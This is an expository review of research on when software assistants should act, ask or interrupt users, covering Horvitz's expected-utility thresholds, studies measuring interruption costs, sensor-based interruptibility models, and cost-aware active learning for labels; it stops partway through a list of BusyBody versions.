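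The calculation is only as good as the six utilities it uses. LookOut came with default utilities that users could replace. Paek and Horvitz built a screen for DeepListener, a system for interpreting spoken replies, where designers ranked the possible responses to each intention and moved sliders to show how much better one was than another.

If Ana wants the calendar, a utility of 0.85 for being asked means that she would be indifferent between being asked and taking a gamble with an 85% chance of the best outcome and a 15% chance of the worst. Few people can say with confidence what odds would make them indifferent. Small errors also matter. If u(D,¬G) is really 0.8 instead of 0.7, the probability at which LookOut should start asking falls from 0.24 to 0.13.

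In *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, Hui and Boutilier (2008) tested whether people could state their preferences about help they had never used. Their software suggested text styles in PowerPoint. Participants repeatedly chose between a toolbar that was always of middling quality and one that was sometimes at its best and otherwise at its worst. Thirteen people only imagined using the toolbars. Eight others completed ten tasks with each option before choosing, and this took them two hours on average, compared with 30 minutes for the first group.

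The two groups gave significantly different utilities overall. Those who had used the toolbars tended to value the help more, even when it was partly wrong. With so few people, only one of the 18 outcomes differed significantly on its own, and Hui and Boutilier could not establish that the second group's answers were more accurate. The study showed more clearly that preferences varied widely among all 21 people, even for help this simple, so one set of default utilities will suit some users badly.

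### Whether the probabilities are right

A system that only ranks emails can still work if all its scores are too high, but Horvitz's rule can choose the wrong action because it compares each score with a fixed threshold. Suppose LookOut's evenly split training set led it to give a score of 0.9 when the true probability was 0.5. LookOut would open the calendar, with a true expected utility of 0.5 for Ana, when asking her would have had an expected utility of 0.775.

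Feedback only partly corrects such errors. Tang and colleagues point out that a system gets feedback when a user rejects a poor suggestion, but if it stays silent it may never learn whether the user needed help. LookOut partly avoided this problem because it also recorded when people opened the calendar themselves. A program that offers advice users would not have looked for has no such record.

The rule also treats the probability and the utilities as separate inputs. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) examines this assumption in medicine, where it fails if doctors define a disease by the outcomes that treatment is supposed to prevent. A similar problem can arise in an interface. A long pause may make it more likely that Ana needs help, but it may also mean she is concentrating and would mind a wrong offer more. The system can still compare expected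 utilities, but it has to revise the utilities along with the probability, which moves the threshold.

### Looking one step ahead

Horvitz's rule covers a single question followed by a decision. Two questions can be worth asking together even when neither is worth asking alone. Suppose an assistant should book a steakhouse only if Ana is free and her colleague eats meat, and that these are independent, each with a probability of 0.5. The probability that both are true is 0.25. If the threshold for booking is 0.6, a yes to one question raises that probability only to 0.5, so neither question alone could change the decision, and each has a value of zero. A yes to both would raise the probability to 1, and the assistant would book.

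An exact calculation requires considering every possible sequence of questions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially. Heckerman and colleagues proposed a shortcut for when no single question is worth its cost. The system ranks the questions by net value, then evaluates the first two together, the first three, and so on. If any group is worth its combined cost, the system asks the first question and repeats the calculation. For large groups, they approximated the combined effect of the answers with a normal distribution.

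The simple method of looking only one step ahead may often be good enough. Heckerman and colleagues cited a 1968 study in which it did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, though they noted that few people had checked. In conversation, unlike in laboratory testing, repeating a question annoys people. DeepListener's designers could draw a curve showing how this annoyance grew with each repetition. In Paek and Horvitz's example, the first three requests hardly bothered the user, but frustration rose steeply after that.

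The illustration gives a missed offer a fixed utility, u(¬A,G), of 0.2, but a system that waits can watch for more evidence and step in later. Tang and colleagues therefore include that option in the value of doing nothing. If it raises u(¬A,G) to 0.5, LookOut should not ask until the probability reaches 0.36.

### Unreliable answers and other people

A user's answer, like a medical test, may be wrong, because the user misheard the question, answered carelessly or was misheard. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a version of the rule in which a doctor withholds treatment below one probability of disease, treats above a higher one, and tests in between. A less accurate test narrows the range in which testing is worthwhile.

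LookOut should also ask over a narrower range of probabilities when some answers are wrong. If 90% of the answers it gets are right and the penalty for asking is unchanged, it should ask only between 0.34 and 0.73, instead of between 0.24 and 0.82. If fewer than about 70% are right, it should never ask.

The user may also not answer at all. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes this problem with software agents that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group. At first, each agent either decided for itself or handed the decision to its user and waited, and this "failed dramatically". If a user didn't reply, the agent could not do its part, and the rest of the team could be left waiting. The researchers then let the agents plan sequences of steps. An agent might ask its user, postpone the meeting to allow more time if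 no reply came, and finally decide for itself. The group used the system for more than six months.

Their other criticism was that earlier rules left out losses to the team. A question that takes 2 points from Ana may also take 1 point from each of five colleagues while they wait for her reply. Horvitz's utilities measure what is best for the user, so they leave out those 5 points unless Ana cares about them. A designer can add them, but then has to decide how much weight to give a colleague's time relative to Ana's.

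Tang and colleagues first exclude any action that the user has not authorised or that is too likely to cause severe harm, and only then compare the expected utilities of the remaining actions. Otherwise, a large enough benefit could justify spending Ana's money without her consent. The system therefore has another reason to ask, which is to get that consent.

### Setting the thresholds by hand

When utilities are hard to find, Horvitz replied, users or designers can set the thresholds directly, as LookOut allowed. The system then only has to compare a probability with the two thresholds. He added that anyone who sets them this way is implicitly assuming some set of utilities.

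That assumption can be calculated from the threshold. In the example, LookOut acts without asking above 0.82, and 0.82/0.18 is about 4.7 (using the unrounded threshold). Someone who chooses this setting assumes that the extra harm of an unwanted window, compared with an unwanted question, is about 4.7 times the harm of delaying wanted help by asking. A setting of 0.95 implies a ratio of 19. A settings screen could show users this ratio so they can judge whether it is what they meant.

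Evidence from medicine suggests that people often would not recognise the right threshold for acting. According to de Rooij and colleagues, most doctors say that when the standard microscope test has found nothing, they would not treat a patient for tuberculosis unless its probability was at least 20% to 50%. Calculations from the harms of the disease and of the treatment put the threshold at about 2% to 3%. A 50% threshold implies that the benefit of treating a sick patient equals the harm of treating a healthy one, while a 2.5% threshold implies that the benefit is 39 times the harm.

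The doctors may be combining the factors badly. Their estimates of the separate risks gave thresholds similar to those from published figures, so the gap seems to appear when they combine the risks. They may also care about something the calculation omits, since many people feel worse about causing harm than about failing to prevent it. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for this. In their formula, a doctor who counts harm from treatment ten times as heavily as harm from the disease would raise a 2.5% threshold to 25%. If that weight reflects what the doctor and patient value, the intuitive threshold is the better one.

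Doctors adjust their thresholds to the stakes. In a South African study that de Rooij and colleagues reviewed, clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. Their decisions implied a threshold of about 80% for stable patients and 3% for unstable ones.

Thresholds typed into a settings screen do not adjust in this way. If Ana sets LookOut to ask between 0.24 and 0.82 during a quiet week, it will keep asking on a busy day when no question is worth her time. To change the thresholds for her, LookOut must estimate how disruptive an interruption would be at that moment.

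## What does an interruption cost, and can a machine predict it?

To adjust its thresholds, LookOut needs an estimate of how much an interruption would harm Ana now, in the same units as the benefit of interrupting her. Researchers have measured this harm by timing how long people take to get back to work, asking them about annoyance and stress, and asking how much they would pay to be left alone. These measures give such different results that which one a designer chooses can determine whether a system ever interrupts.

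### Getting back to the task

In *Leveraging Characteristics of Task Structure to Predict the Cost of Interruption*, Iqbal and Bailey (2006) measured resumption lag, the time between closing an interrupting window and making the first visible move in the original task. Twelve people edited short videos, planned routes and corrected documents, in tasks of five or six minutes each. An experimenter watching a copy of the screen interrupted them twice per task, always at a boundary between two steps, such as after the last cut to a clip and before adding transitions. Each time, a window covered their work with a question about what they would do with some imaginary shares, which took about 20 seconds to answer.

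The lag was longer at boundaries between small steps than between major parts of the task. It was also longer when people had to remember something across the boundary, such as a seven-digit number, and when the next step was hard. Together these features explained 26% of the variation in the lag. Iqbal and Bailey trained a small neural network to predict from these features whether an interruption at a boundary would be slightly, moderately or highly disruptive, then tested it on 12 new people making collages and designing forms. The typical lag was 0.46 seconds at boundaries classed as slightly disruptive, 1.01 seconds at moderately disruptive ones and 1.70 seconds at highly disruptive ones.

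Even the largest of these differences is little more than a second, but all of the interruptions came at boundaries. In earlier experiments that Iqbal and Bailey cite, people interrupted at random moments took up to 30% longer to resume than people interrupted at boundaries and made up to twice as many errors.

A short resumption lag also doesn't prove that someone remembers what they were doing, because a person who has forgotten the goal may still click promptly. Cutrell, Czerwinski and Horvitz (2001) found that instant messages arriving early in a search task were more likely than later ones to make people forget what they were looking for.

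### Annoyance, speed and stress

Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), tested whether the timing of an interruption affects people's mood as well as their speed. They first had 25 people watch recordings of computer tasks and list the steps. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be breaks between steps that most viewers agreed on, and that the worst would be moments in the middle of steps that few agreed on. Sixteen people then edited text, summarised video clips and searched for publications. A full-screen news item interrupted them at the predicted best moment, the predicted worst moment or a random moment, or did not appear.

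People rated their annoyance 56% higher and their frustration 49% higher at the worst moments than at the best. (The paper's introduction describes the 56% as a reduction from worst to best, but a 56% rise is equivalent to a 36% reduction.) Timing had no detectable effect on how long the tasks took or on resumption lag. The software logged events only to the second, so it could easily have missed differences as small as those Iqbal and Bailey later measured.

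Comparing the best moments with random ones is more useful to a designer than comparing them with the worst, because no real program is designed to interrupt at the worst moment. Annoyance was 43% higher at random moments than at the best ones, but with only 16 people that difference was not statistically significant. Time pressure was the only rating that differed significantly between random and best moments. In the video task, an interruption at the worst moment also covered the clip people were trying to follow, so some of the annoyance was about missing the video.

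Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, found a cost that timing the work would not reveal. Forty-eight people, most of them German students, played a human resources manager answering three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, someone playing their supervisor phoned or messaged every two minutes with a question, either about staff or about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to order for a party.

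Excluding the time spent on the questions, people finished an interrupted batch in about 20.5 minutes and an uninterrupted one in 22.8. When interrupted, they made no more errors and were just as polite, though their emails were a word or two shorter. Their stress ratings rose from 6.9 to over 9 on a 20-point scale, and their frustration and effort ratings rose too. Mark and her colleagues think people hurried to make up for the time they expected to lose. A system that learned only from task times would learn to interrupt more often.

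The result may not hold elsewhere. The emails were short and separate, so people had little to forget between one and the next, and the experiment could not show whether they would adapt or wear out over weeks. *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time* (2010), a working paper, instead reported that interruptions lengthened the task and did not affect stress.

### The 23-minute figure

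NZ Skeptics' *23 Minutes to regain focus* (2023) found many websites claiming that it takes 23 minutes and 15 seconds to regain focus after an interruption. *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, a press summary from Gloria Mark's university, UC Irvine, attributes to her the finding that people need over 23 minutes to "fully regain focus".

Mark gave the number in an interview with Gallup, which The News & Advance dates to 2006, but she was describing how long people took to return to interrupted work. Her team had shadowed 36 office workers. When the workers resumed an interrupted task on the same day, it took them 23 minutes and 15 seconds on average to return to it, with about two other tasks in between.

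The closest published figure comes from *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), a study of 24 workers at a company providing technology and accounting services. They resumed 77% of interrupted work the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. The standard deviation was nearly 55 minutes, so a minority of very long gaps must have raised the average. In about half of all interruptions, the workers broke off of their own accord.

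These figures measure how long a task lay untouched, and people spent much of that time on other work, so someone who leaves a report to fix a colleague's problem and returns 25 minutes later has not lost 25 minutes. Some workers described losing time, for example by forgetting what they had been testing and testing it again, but the researchers did not time these losses separately. The 2008 experiment does not report a recovery time.

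The confusion would be serious for an interface that weighs costs. If Ana's time is worth $30 an hour, 23 minutes comes to about $11.50, while a resumption lag of 1.7 seconds comes to about 1.4 cents. A program using the larger figure would almost never ask her anything, while one using the smaller figure would have hardly any reason not to ask.

### Putting a price on being left alone

In *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), Horvitz and Apacible asked people how much they would pay to avoid a particular disturbance in a particular situation. Someone might pay $5 to avoid a phone call during a presentation, but only ten cents to avoid a small silent notice while browsing. Medical decision analysts had long used such "willingness to pay" questions. A single dollar amount can reflect lost time, irritation and embarrassment, and it can be compared directly with the value of a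 message.

But nobody pays, and people may be poor judges of a disturbance they are only imagining. Hui and Boutilier found something similar when they asked people to value software help they had never used. The amounts also depend on income, so a company that added them up would protect the attention of its best-paid staff most, even if everyone minded interruptions equally. Ana's price leaves out delays to her colleagues and any harm she doesn't notice, such as a mistake she makes ten minutes later.

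Once a person has set prices, the system can calculate the *expected cost of interruption*, or ECI:

ECI(*D*) = Σ p(*S*|E) · C(*D*, *S*)

*D* is a kind of disturbance, such as a phone call, and *S* is a state the user might be in, such as busy or free. C(*D*, *S*) is the price the user put on that disturbance in that state, and p(*S*|E) is the probability of the state given the evidence E. The sum runs over all the states.

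Suppose Ana sets the cost of an alert at $1 when she is busy and nothing when she is free, and the system estimates a 0.7 probability that she is busy. The expected cost is 0.7 × $1 + 0.3 × $0 = $0.70, so an alert worth $0.50 to her now should wait. It should appear only if the probability that she is busy falls below 0.5.

The $0.50 has to be what Ana would lose by seeing the alert later, which may be much less than the message is worth. For example, she loses nothing by reading about a $100 refund after lunch.

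The software can also choose a less disruptive way to interrupt. The Notification Platform, an earlier Microsoft system, compared six ways, from a ringing telephone to a silent thumbnail. If Ana priced a silent thumbnail at $0.20 when busy, its expected cost would be $0.14, and the system could use one to show her the $0.50 alert immediately, provided she would notice it.

### Learning the probabilities

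The dollar prices come from the user, but the system has to estimate the probabilities from what it can observe. Horvitz and Apacible built the Interruption Workbench to do this. It filmed office workers over the shoulder while recording which programs they used, how often they switched programs, what was on their calendars, whether anyone was talking and whether the workers were facing the screen. The workers later watched the film and marked when an interruption would have had a low, medium or high cost.

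The tool cut each person's five hours of film into two-second pieces and used 85% of them to train a Bayesian network, the kind of probability model that Lumière used. On the remaining pieces, the network identified the right cost level 73% of the time for one participant and 64% for another. Always guessing each person's most common level would have been right 53% and 37% of the time, respectively.

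The test was easier than it sounds, because most test pieces fell within seconds of training pieces with the same label. The researchers had picked the test pieces at random, and the first participant's cost level changed only 202 times in 9,384 pieces, about once every minute and a half. Testing on data from a different day would have better shown how the model would perform in use.

A model trained on one person and tested on the other was right only 28% or 32% of the time, depending on which person it was trained on. Both results were worse than guessing the most common level. A model trained on three people did better, but those three included the two people it was tested on, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work for someone new.

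For *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2003), Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues wanted to find out which sensors were worth building before they built any. They recorded 602 hours of sound and video in the offices of four university administrators. About twice an hour, the equipment played a spoken prompt for the administrators to rate how interruptible they were on a scale of one to five. Student assistants then reviewed the five minutes before each of the 672 prompts and noted 23 things a sensor might detect, such as speech, phone use and the number of visitors.

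The researchers tried several kinds of model for separating the least interruptible moments from all the others. The most accurate was right 78% of the time, and much of its success came from data on whether anyone was talking. In *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (2004), Fogarty, Hudson and Lai showed that real sensors could be accurate enough to replace the students' notes.

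*BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) described a system that worked without the film. At random moments, a harp sounded and a small window opened for the user to click "Busy" or "Not Busy". These probes disappeared after a minute. Users chose how many they would accept per hour and could silence them for a day. The system logged users' computer activity, meetings, location and conversations, and regularly retrained a personal model on their answers.

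Four Microsoft employees used BusyBody for several weeks. The models were right 87% of the time for a program manager, 70% for the leader of a development team, and 85% and 71% for two developers. If a user ignored a probe while typing or talking, the researchers labeled the user as busy. This is a reasonable guess, but some of the labels therefore came from the same activity the model used for its predictions. The participants found the probes "somewhat annoying", and in 2008 the researchers compared policies for deciding when to show them.

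### What the accuracies should be compared with

BusyBody's table of results gives the number of training cases and the accuracy for each person, but not how often that person was busy, so readers can't tell from it how much the models had learned. If the program manager was busy 85% of the time, for example, a program that always answered "busy" would do almost as well as the model's 87%.

The other studies published enough to make the comparison. The office study's individual baselines follow from how often each administrator gave the least interruptible rating:

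| Model | Accuracy | Always giving the commonest answer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruption Workbench, participant 1 | 73% | 53% | 20 |
| Interruption Workbench, participant 2 | 64% | 37% | 27 |
| Office recordings, all four people | 78% | 68% | 10 |
| Office recordings, administrator 1 | 69% | 59% | 10 |
| Office recordings, administrator 2 | 82% | 74% | 8 |
| Office recordings, administrator 3 | 75% | 65% | 9 |
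| Office recordings, administrator 4 | 76% | 71% | 5 |
| Iqbal and Bailey's network on new tasks | 53% | 47% | 6 |

Administrator 2's model has the highest accuracy in the table but one of the smaller gains. The differences between BusyBody's four users could likewise reflect how varied their days were more than how well the method worked. Iqbal and Bailey compared their 53% accuracy with a chance rate of 33%, but always answering "low" would have been right 47% of the time, because the lags in their second experiment were not spread evenly over the three classes. Their network's better result was that its three predicted classes differed in average lag.

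A model's predictions can also be compared with people's. Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues (2005), in a longer article also called *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*, had 40 people watch clips of administrators they did not know and judge whether the administrators could be interrupted. The viewers were right 77% of the time, and an improved model was right 82% of the time. Close colleagues might have done better than the viewers. In Mark, Gonzalez and Harris's study, people in neighbouring cubicles listened for a natural break before they spoke.

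Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, which an interface should not do. In the 2003 office study, the administrators rated themselves least interruptible at 215 of the 672 prompts, and the 78% model recognised only 118 of those moments. The researchers described another version as avoiding unwanted interruptions in 90% of its predictions, but that figure includes the many predictions made when an interruption would have been fine. This version still missed 70 of the 215 bad moments, or about a third.

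Whether the 78% model is worth having depends on the stakes. Suppose an alert had arrived at each of the 672 prompts, and that interrupting at a bad moment costs $1 while holding an alert back at a good moment costs $0.50:

- Always interrupting costs 215 × $1 = $215.
- Always holding back costs 457 × $0.50 = $228.50.
- Following the model costs $122, for 97 bad interruptions and 50 needless delays.

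If a needless delay costs only $0.10, however, always holding back costs about $46 and following the model costs $102. The model's yes-or-no predictions do better than a fixed rule only if a needless delay costs between about $0.24 and $2.36. A system that used the underlying probabilities, as the ECI formula does, could adjust to these costs, but only if the probabilities were accurate, and none of these studies reported checking that.

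### Asking about the cost itself

If a system can't confidently predict how disruptive an interruption would be, it can sometimes ask the user beforehand. *Bayesphone* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2005) describes a mobile phone that decides whether to ring or send a caller to voicemail. A major uncertainty is whether its owner will attend the meetings on their calendar.

Suppose Ana has a 0.6 probability of attending a meeting. Taking a call would cost her $5 there and $0.50 anywhere else, so the expected cost is 0.6 × $5 + 0.4 × $0.50 = $3.20. If missing her manager's call costs her $2, the phone should send the call to voicemail. But if the phone asked her beforehand and she said she was skipping the meeting, it could ring, and the cost would be $0.50 instead of $2. That answer has a 0.4 probability, so asking saves an expected $0.60 per call from her manager.

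Bayesphone multiplied such savings by how often each group of callers usually phoned at that time, then subtracted the cost of asking. If the question costs Ana $0.40, it is worth asking when her manager is likely to call once during the meeting, but not when the manager calls during only one meeting in four. In a test on 100 appointments, the models correctly predicted attendance 92% of the time and the level of interruption cost 81%. Only two team members had used the phone, for four months, and the team had not formally tested how well it handled calls.

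### Waiting for a better moment

A busy person will usually be free before long. Achloptas and Horvitz, in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, analysed a policy that holds an alert until the user is free or a deadline passes. If the user becomes free before the deadline, the only harm is the delay; otherwise, the alert arrives late and still interrupts them.

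Let *c* be the cost of interrupting a busy user, f(*t*) the loss from seeing the message *t* seconds late, and g(*t*) the probability that the user is still busy after *t* seconds. The expected cost of setting the deadline at *t* is:

W(*t*) = (*c* + f(*t*)) · g(*t*) + ∫₀ᵗ f(*s*) · (−g′(*s*)) d*s*

The term before the plus sign covers the case where the user is still busy at the deadline. The integral adds up the losses from delay for each earlier time *s* at which the user might become free, weighted by how likely that time is.

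The formula gives a simple rule if a busy user has the same probability λ of becoming free in any given second, however long they have been busy. Waiting one more second then has a λ chance of avoiding the interruption, which saves λ*c* on average. The system should keep waiting while the message loses less than λ*c* of its value per second. The best deadline, if there is one, is when the rate of loss rises to λ*c*.

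With busy spells averaging 43 seconds, λ is 1/43. If interrupting Ana costs $1, λ*c* is about 2.3 cents per second. A news item that loses a tenth of a cent in value per second should wait until she is free, for an expected loss of about 4 cents. A message from a colleague who is stuck without her might lose 5 cents per second. Waiting until she is free would cost $2.15 on average, so the system should interrupt her immediately for $1.

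A reminder about a train is different, because delay hardly matters at first and then matters a great deal. The system should set its deadline at the point where waiting starts to lose more than 2.3 cents per second. It must also check that setting this deadline is better than waiting until Ana is free, however long that takes, since she may well be free before the deadline.

The 43-second figure comes from 4,803 busy spells that the researchers recorded among 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. Most spells ended within a minute or two, which suggests that short delays could avoid many interruptions. But the employees had defined "busy" in advance, using rules about which program was active and whether the office microphone picked up conversation. If Ana defined "busy" as working in Word, glancing at a web page ends the spell, even if she is still composing a sentence in her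 head.

An alert may also have to wait longer than half the average busy spell. Achloptas and Horvitz used that figure to estimate the wait for two people from the Interruption Workbench study, but it is correct only if all spells are equally long. When spells vary in length, an alert is more likely to arrive during a long one. The average wait calculated from the mean and standard deviation for the 113 employees is about 53 seconds.

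### Assistants that interject while people program

Researchers now often test these ideas in programming tools, because a code editor can track much of what its user is doing. Even a suggestion that the programmer rejects takes time to read. In *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023), Mozannar, Bansal, Fourney and Horvitz used records from GitHub Copilot, which proposes code as people type, to predict whether a programmer would accept a suggestion. The editor could then hide suggestions that were unlikely to be worth the time spent reading them. The researchers tested the method on past sessions, so they could measure what it would have hidden but not how people would have worked without those suggestions.

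Assistants built on newer language models can also start a conversation about the code. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added such an assistant to a commercial code editor, and 15 professional developers used it for five days on their own projects. It volunteered advice on code quality when a developer gave it an unclear instruction, rejected one of its edits or committed a change (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). A developer interviewed during the design had asked for reviews after the code was ready, not while they were still writing it.

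The assistant stepped in to offer help 229 times, about three times per developer per day. Developers engaged with 52% of the offers that came after a commit but dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task, such as after a rejected edit. This fits the laboratory finding that people mind interruptions less between steps.

However, the study varied the content and placement of the offers along with their timing. After a commit, a pop-up at the corner of the screen offered to review the finished work. After a rejected edit, a cue inside the code offered more help with something the developer had just turned down. People might have dismissed the second kind of offer whenever it came. Engaging with an offer also doesn't show that the advice improved the code.

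Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took an average of 45 seconds to interpret well-timed unprompted suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for answers they had requested. The researchers took this as a sign that the suggestions fitted what developers were already thinking about. Requested answers may instead have taken longer because developers ask about harder problems.

*Assistance or Disruption?* also based its assistant's timing on earlier research into interruptions, but its three versions differed in initiative and visible presence as well as timing. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers could have a code editor prepare a suggestion and randomly show it either immediately or after the next commit. Adamczyk and Bailey did something similar with news items in 2004.

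An assistant can usually hold advice on code quality safely until the programmer commits, because the advice will be almost as useful then. It may need to ask what the programmer wants earlier, because by the time of the commit it may have built the wrong thing.

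## When is a label worth interrupting someone for?

To learn when not to interrupt people, BusyBody asked them at random moments whether they were busy. Each question took some of the user's attention immediately, and the answer was useful only if it improved later predictions. Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007), in *Selective Supervision*, showed how a program can weigh that benefit against the burden on the user before it asks. The program measures the harm from the model's mistakes and the burden of providing a label in the same unit, and requests the label only if the expected reduction in harm is larger than the burden.

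### Pricing mistakes and labels

Suppose a program sorts Ana's voicemail into urgent and not urgent, and learns from messages she has labelled. The method starts with a *risk matrix*, which lists what each kind of mistake costs:

| | Sorted as urgent | Sorted as not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Really urgent | 0 | R₁₂ |
| Really not urgent | R₂₁ | 0 |

R₁₂ is the cost of missing an urgent message, and R₂₁ is the cost of a false alarm. Let *p*ᵢ be the model's probability that message *i* is urgent. The total risk on the messages Ana has already labelled is:

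J_L = Σ (urgent) R₁₂(1 − *p*ᵢ) + Σ (not urgent) R₂₁ *p*ᵢ

The model can still get these messages wrong, because it learns general patterns and does not memorise the labels. For the unlabelled messages nobody knows the right answer, so the model's own probability has to stand in for it:

J_U ≈ Σ (R₁₂ + R₂₁) · *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

If both kinds of mistake cost $10, a message with a probability of 0.5 adds $5 to the risk, one at 0.9 adds $1.80, and one at 0.99 adds about $0.20. (A program that always chose the likelier class would risk only $1 at 0.9, so the formula somewhat overstates the danger.)

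To value a label it does not yet have, the program first supposes that Ana called message *j* urgent, updates the model and recalculates the total risk, J⁺. It then does the same for "not urgent", which gives J⁻. The value of the label is the expected fall in total risk minus its price, C_j:

VOI(*j*) = (J_L + J_U) − [*p*_j · J⁺ + (1 − *p*_j) · J⁻] − C_j

Kapoor and colleagues call this the value of information, although it is a net value. If a label would cut the total risk from $620 to $616, and listening to the message costs Ana $0.90 of her time, the label has a net value of $3.10.

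The program requests the label with the highest net value, updates the model and repeats the calculation. It stops when even the best remaining label has a negative net value. Like Horvitz's rule, it looks only one step ahead, so it may stop too early. The formula also covers only the messages already on the server, so it undervalues each label if the program will sort next year's voicemail too.

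Earlier active-learning methods tried to minimise the number of mistakes, and they usually treated every label as equally cheap. A common rule was to ask about the case the model was least sure of. Kapoor and colleagues compared the approaches on artificial data. When all mistakes had the same cost and so did all labels, the most valuable labels were for points nearest the boundary between the two classes, which the older rule would also have chosen. When mistakes about one class cost ten times as much, the most valuable labels were for points near the boundary that probably belonged to that class. When labels for one class cost 25% more, the most valuable labels were for points that probably belonged to the other class. A rule based only on uncertainty would ignore both changes in cost. It would also give the program no reason to stop asking, since an extra label is unlikely to do harm if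 it is free.

### The voicemail experiment

Kapoor and colleagues tested the method on 207 voicemails that one person had received over eight months. Their classifier ignored the words and used the caller's pitch, pauses and speaking rate, together with facts such as the time of the call. They priced a label at one cent per second of message, which values listening at $36 an hour, and each mistake at $10. Every run began with one labelled message in each class and added 20 more. These are the averages over 20 runs:

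| Task | Accuracy, labels chosen by value | Accuracy, random labels | Total cost, labels chosen by value | Total cost, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the caller personally close? | 72.9% | 67.8% | $518.50 | $635.00 |
| Is the call from a mobile phone? | 66.9% | 63.0% | $632.20 | $727.60 |
| Is the message urgent? | 53.2% | 53.2% | $899.50 | $913.00 |

Choosing by value also did better than choosing the most uncertain message, or the message likely to change the model most. Most of the saving came from fewer mistakes. On the first task, a gain of 5.1 percentage points in accuracy over the 185 unlabelled messages means nine or ten fewer mistakes, or about $94 of the $116.50 saved. The rest presumably came from choosing shorter messages. On urgency, the method made no significant difference. Kapoor and colleagues suspected that the classes were too hard to separate with these features,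 in which case no choice of labels would have helped much.

The experiment did not test the stopping rule, because every method received 20 labels. It also interrupted nobody, since the labels already existed.

A program can sometimes reduce the effort of labeling by asking a person to read less. In *Towards Anytime Active Learning*, Ramirez-Loaiza, Culotta and Bilgic (2013) let the program stop an expert after the first few words of a document and take their best guess. In one test, a model trained on guesses from ten words each was about as accurate after 5,000 words of reading as one trained on labels from full documents was after 25,000. The best stopping point varied between document collections. The "experts" were classifiers, and the researchers measured reading effort only by word count, so the result leaves out the effort a person needs to switch between documents.

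### Asking during someone's day

Voicemails stay on the server, so a program can compare them all before choosing one. BusyBody has to decide whether to ask about this minute of Ana's day before it has seen the next. Kapoor and Horvitz, in *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling*, adapted the method by calculating a *value of probing* at each moment:

VOP = *k* · Δ − C

Here *k* is the number of future cases the model will handle, Δ is how much the label should reduce the expected loss on each one, and C is the expected cost of the probe. The program estimates Δ from a buffer of recent moments, assuming the near future will resemble them. If the result is positive, the program asks for the label.

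A later field study, *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2008), set the cost of a probe at $2 if the user was busy and $1 if not, and used a 30-minute horizon. Suppose a label would cut the expected loss by $0.05 a minute over that horizon, making it worth $1.50. If the probability that Ana is busy is 0.3, the expected cost of a probe is 0.3 × $2 + 0.7 × $1 = $1.30, so BusyBody should ask. If the probability is 0.7, the expected cost is $1.70, so it should not. The expected cost equals the label's value at a probability of 0.5.

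The choice of horizon can matter more than Ana's state. BusyBody should ask however busy she is if the horizon is 60 minutes, because the same label would then be worth $3, and should never ask if it is ten minutes, because the label would be worth only $0.50. A long horizon therefore produces many questions early on, when each answer can improve the largest number of later predictions. Half an hour seems short for a model that may run for years, but a longer horizon depends more on Ana's habits staying the same.

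Using the model to decide when to ask for its own training labels causes two problems. If the model is poor, the program will ask at poor moments. The program will also probe less often when Ana is probably busy, because the interruption would be more disruptive, so it will collect fewer examples of the moments it most needs to recognise.

Kapoor and Horvitz first tried the method on answers that BusyBody had already collected from a program manager and a developer. With six labels, the manager's model was right 68% of the time, compared with 59% when the six were chosen at random. With three labels, the developer's model was right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for three chosen at random. These are strong results for so few labels, but the developer's percentages are consistent with a test set of only 26 cases, and the paper does not give the share of cases in which each person was busy.

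### Forgetting and recalling old answers

Ana's old answers may not apply to what she is doing now. An hour of reading email may mean she is busy if she is at the office but idle if she is at home. If BusyBody cannot detect where she is, the labels from the two places will seem to contradict each other.

Kapoor and Horvitz, in *On Discarding, Caching, and Recalling Samples in Active Learning* (2007), dealt with this by valuing old labels as well as new ones. Let J be the expected loss on the cases in the buffer:

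Value of forgetting label *i* = J − J(without *i*)

Value of recalling label *i* = J − J(with *i*)

If the model would do better on recent cases without a label, the program moves the label into storage. It also checks the stored labels and brings back any that would now help. Recalling a label doesn't interrupt Ana because she has already answered the question. When she goes home, BusyBody could set aside her office answers and bring back last weekend's, even with no record of the move.

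In simulations on data from a program manager and a developer, forgetting and recalling saved many questions:

| | Questions | Total cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, value of probing only | 109 | $316 | 66.2% |
| Manager, with forgetting and recalling | 35 | $172 | 68.3% |
| Developer, value of probing only | 39 | $77 | 89.0% |
| Developer, with forgetting and recalling | 12 | $34 | 85.6% |

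The developer's model lost some accuracy, but the saving in questions more than made up for it at these prices.

A weakness of this method is that the program calculates the expected loss from its own probabilities. Dropping a label that contradicts the others can make the model more confident, and so lower its estimated loss, even if Ana's answer was correct. An overconfident model will then undervalue asking her again.

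### The 2008 field study

The 2008 study tested the approach on people at work. Kapoor and Horvitz recruited 44 Microsoft employees and analysed data from 37 of them, after losing the rest to failed installations, a hardware fault and missing logs. For two weeks, each person used one of four versions of BusyBody:

- The random version asked four times an hour, unless the user changed the rate.
- The uncertainty version asked whenever the probability that the user was busy lay between 0.25 and 0.75.
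- The decision-theoretic version asked whenever the value of probing was positive.
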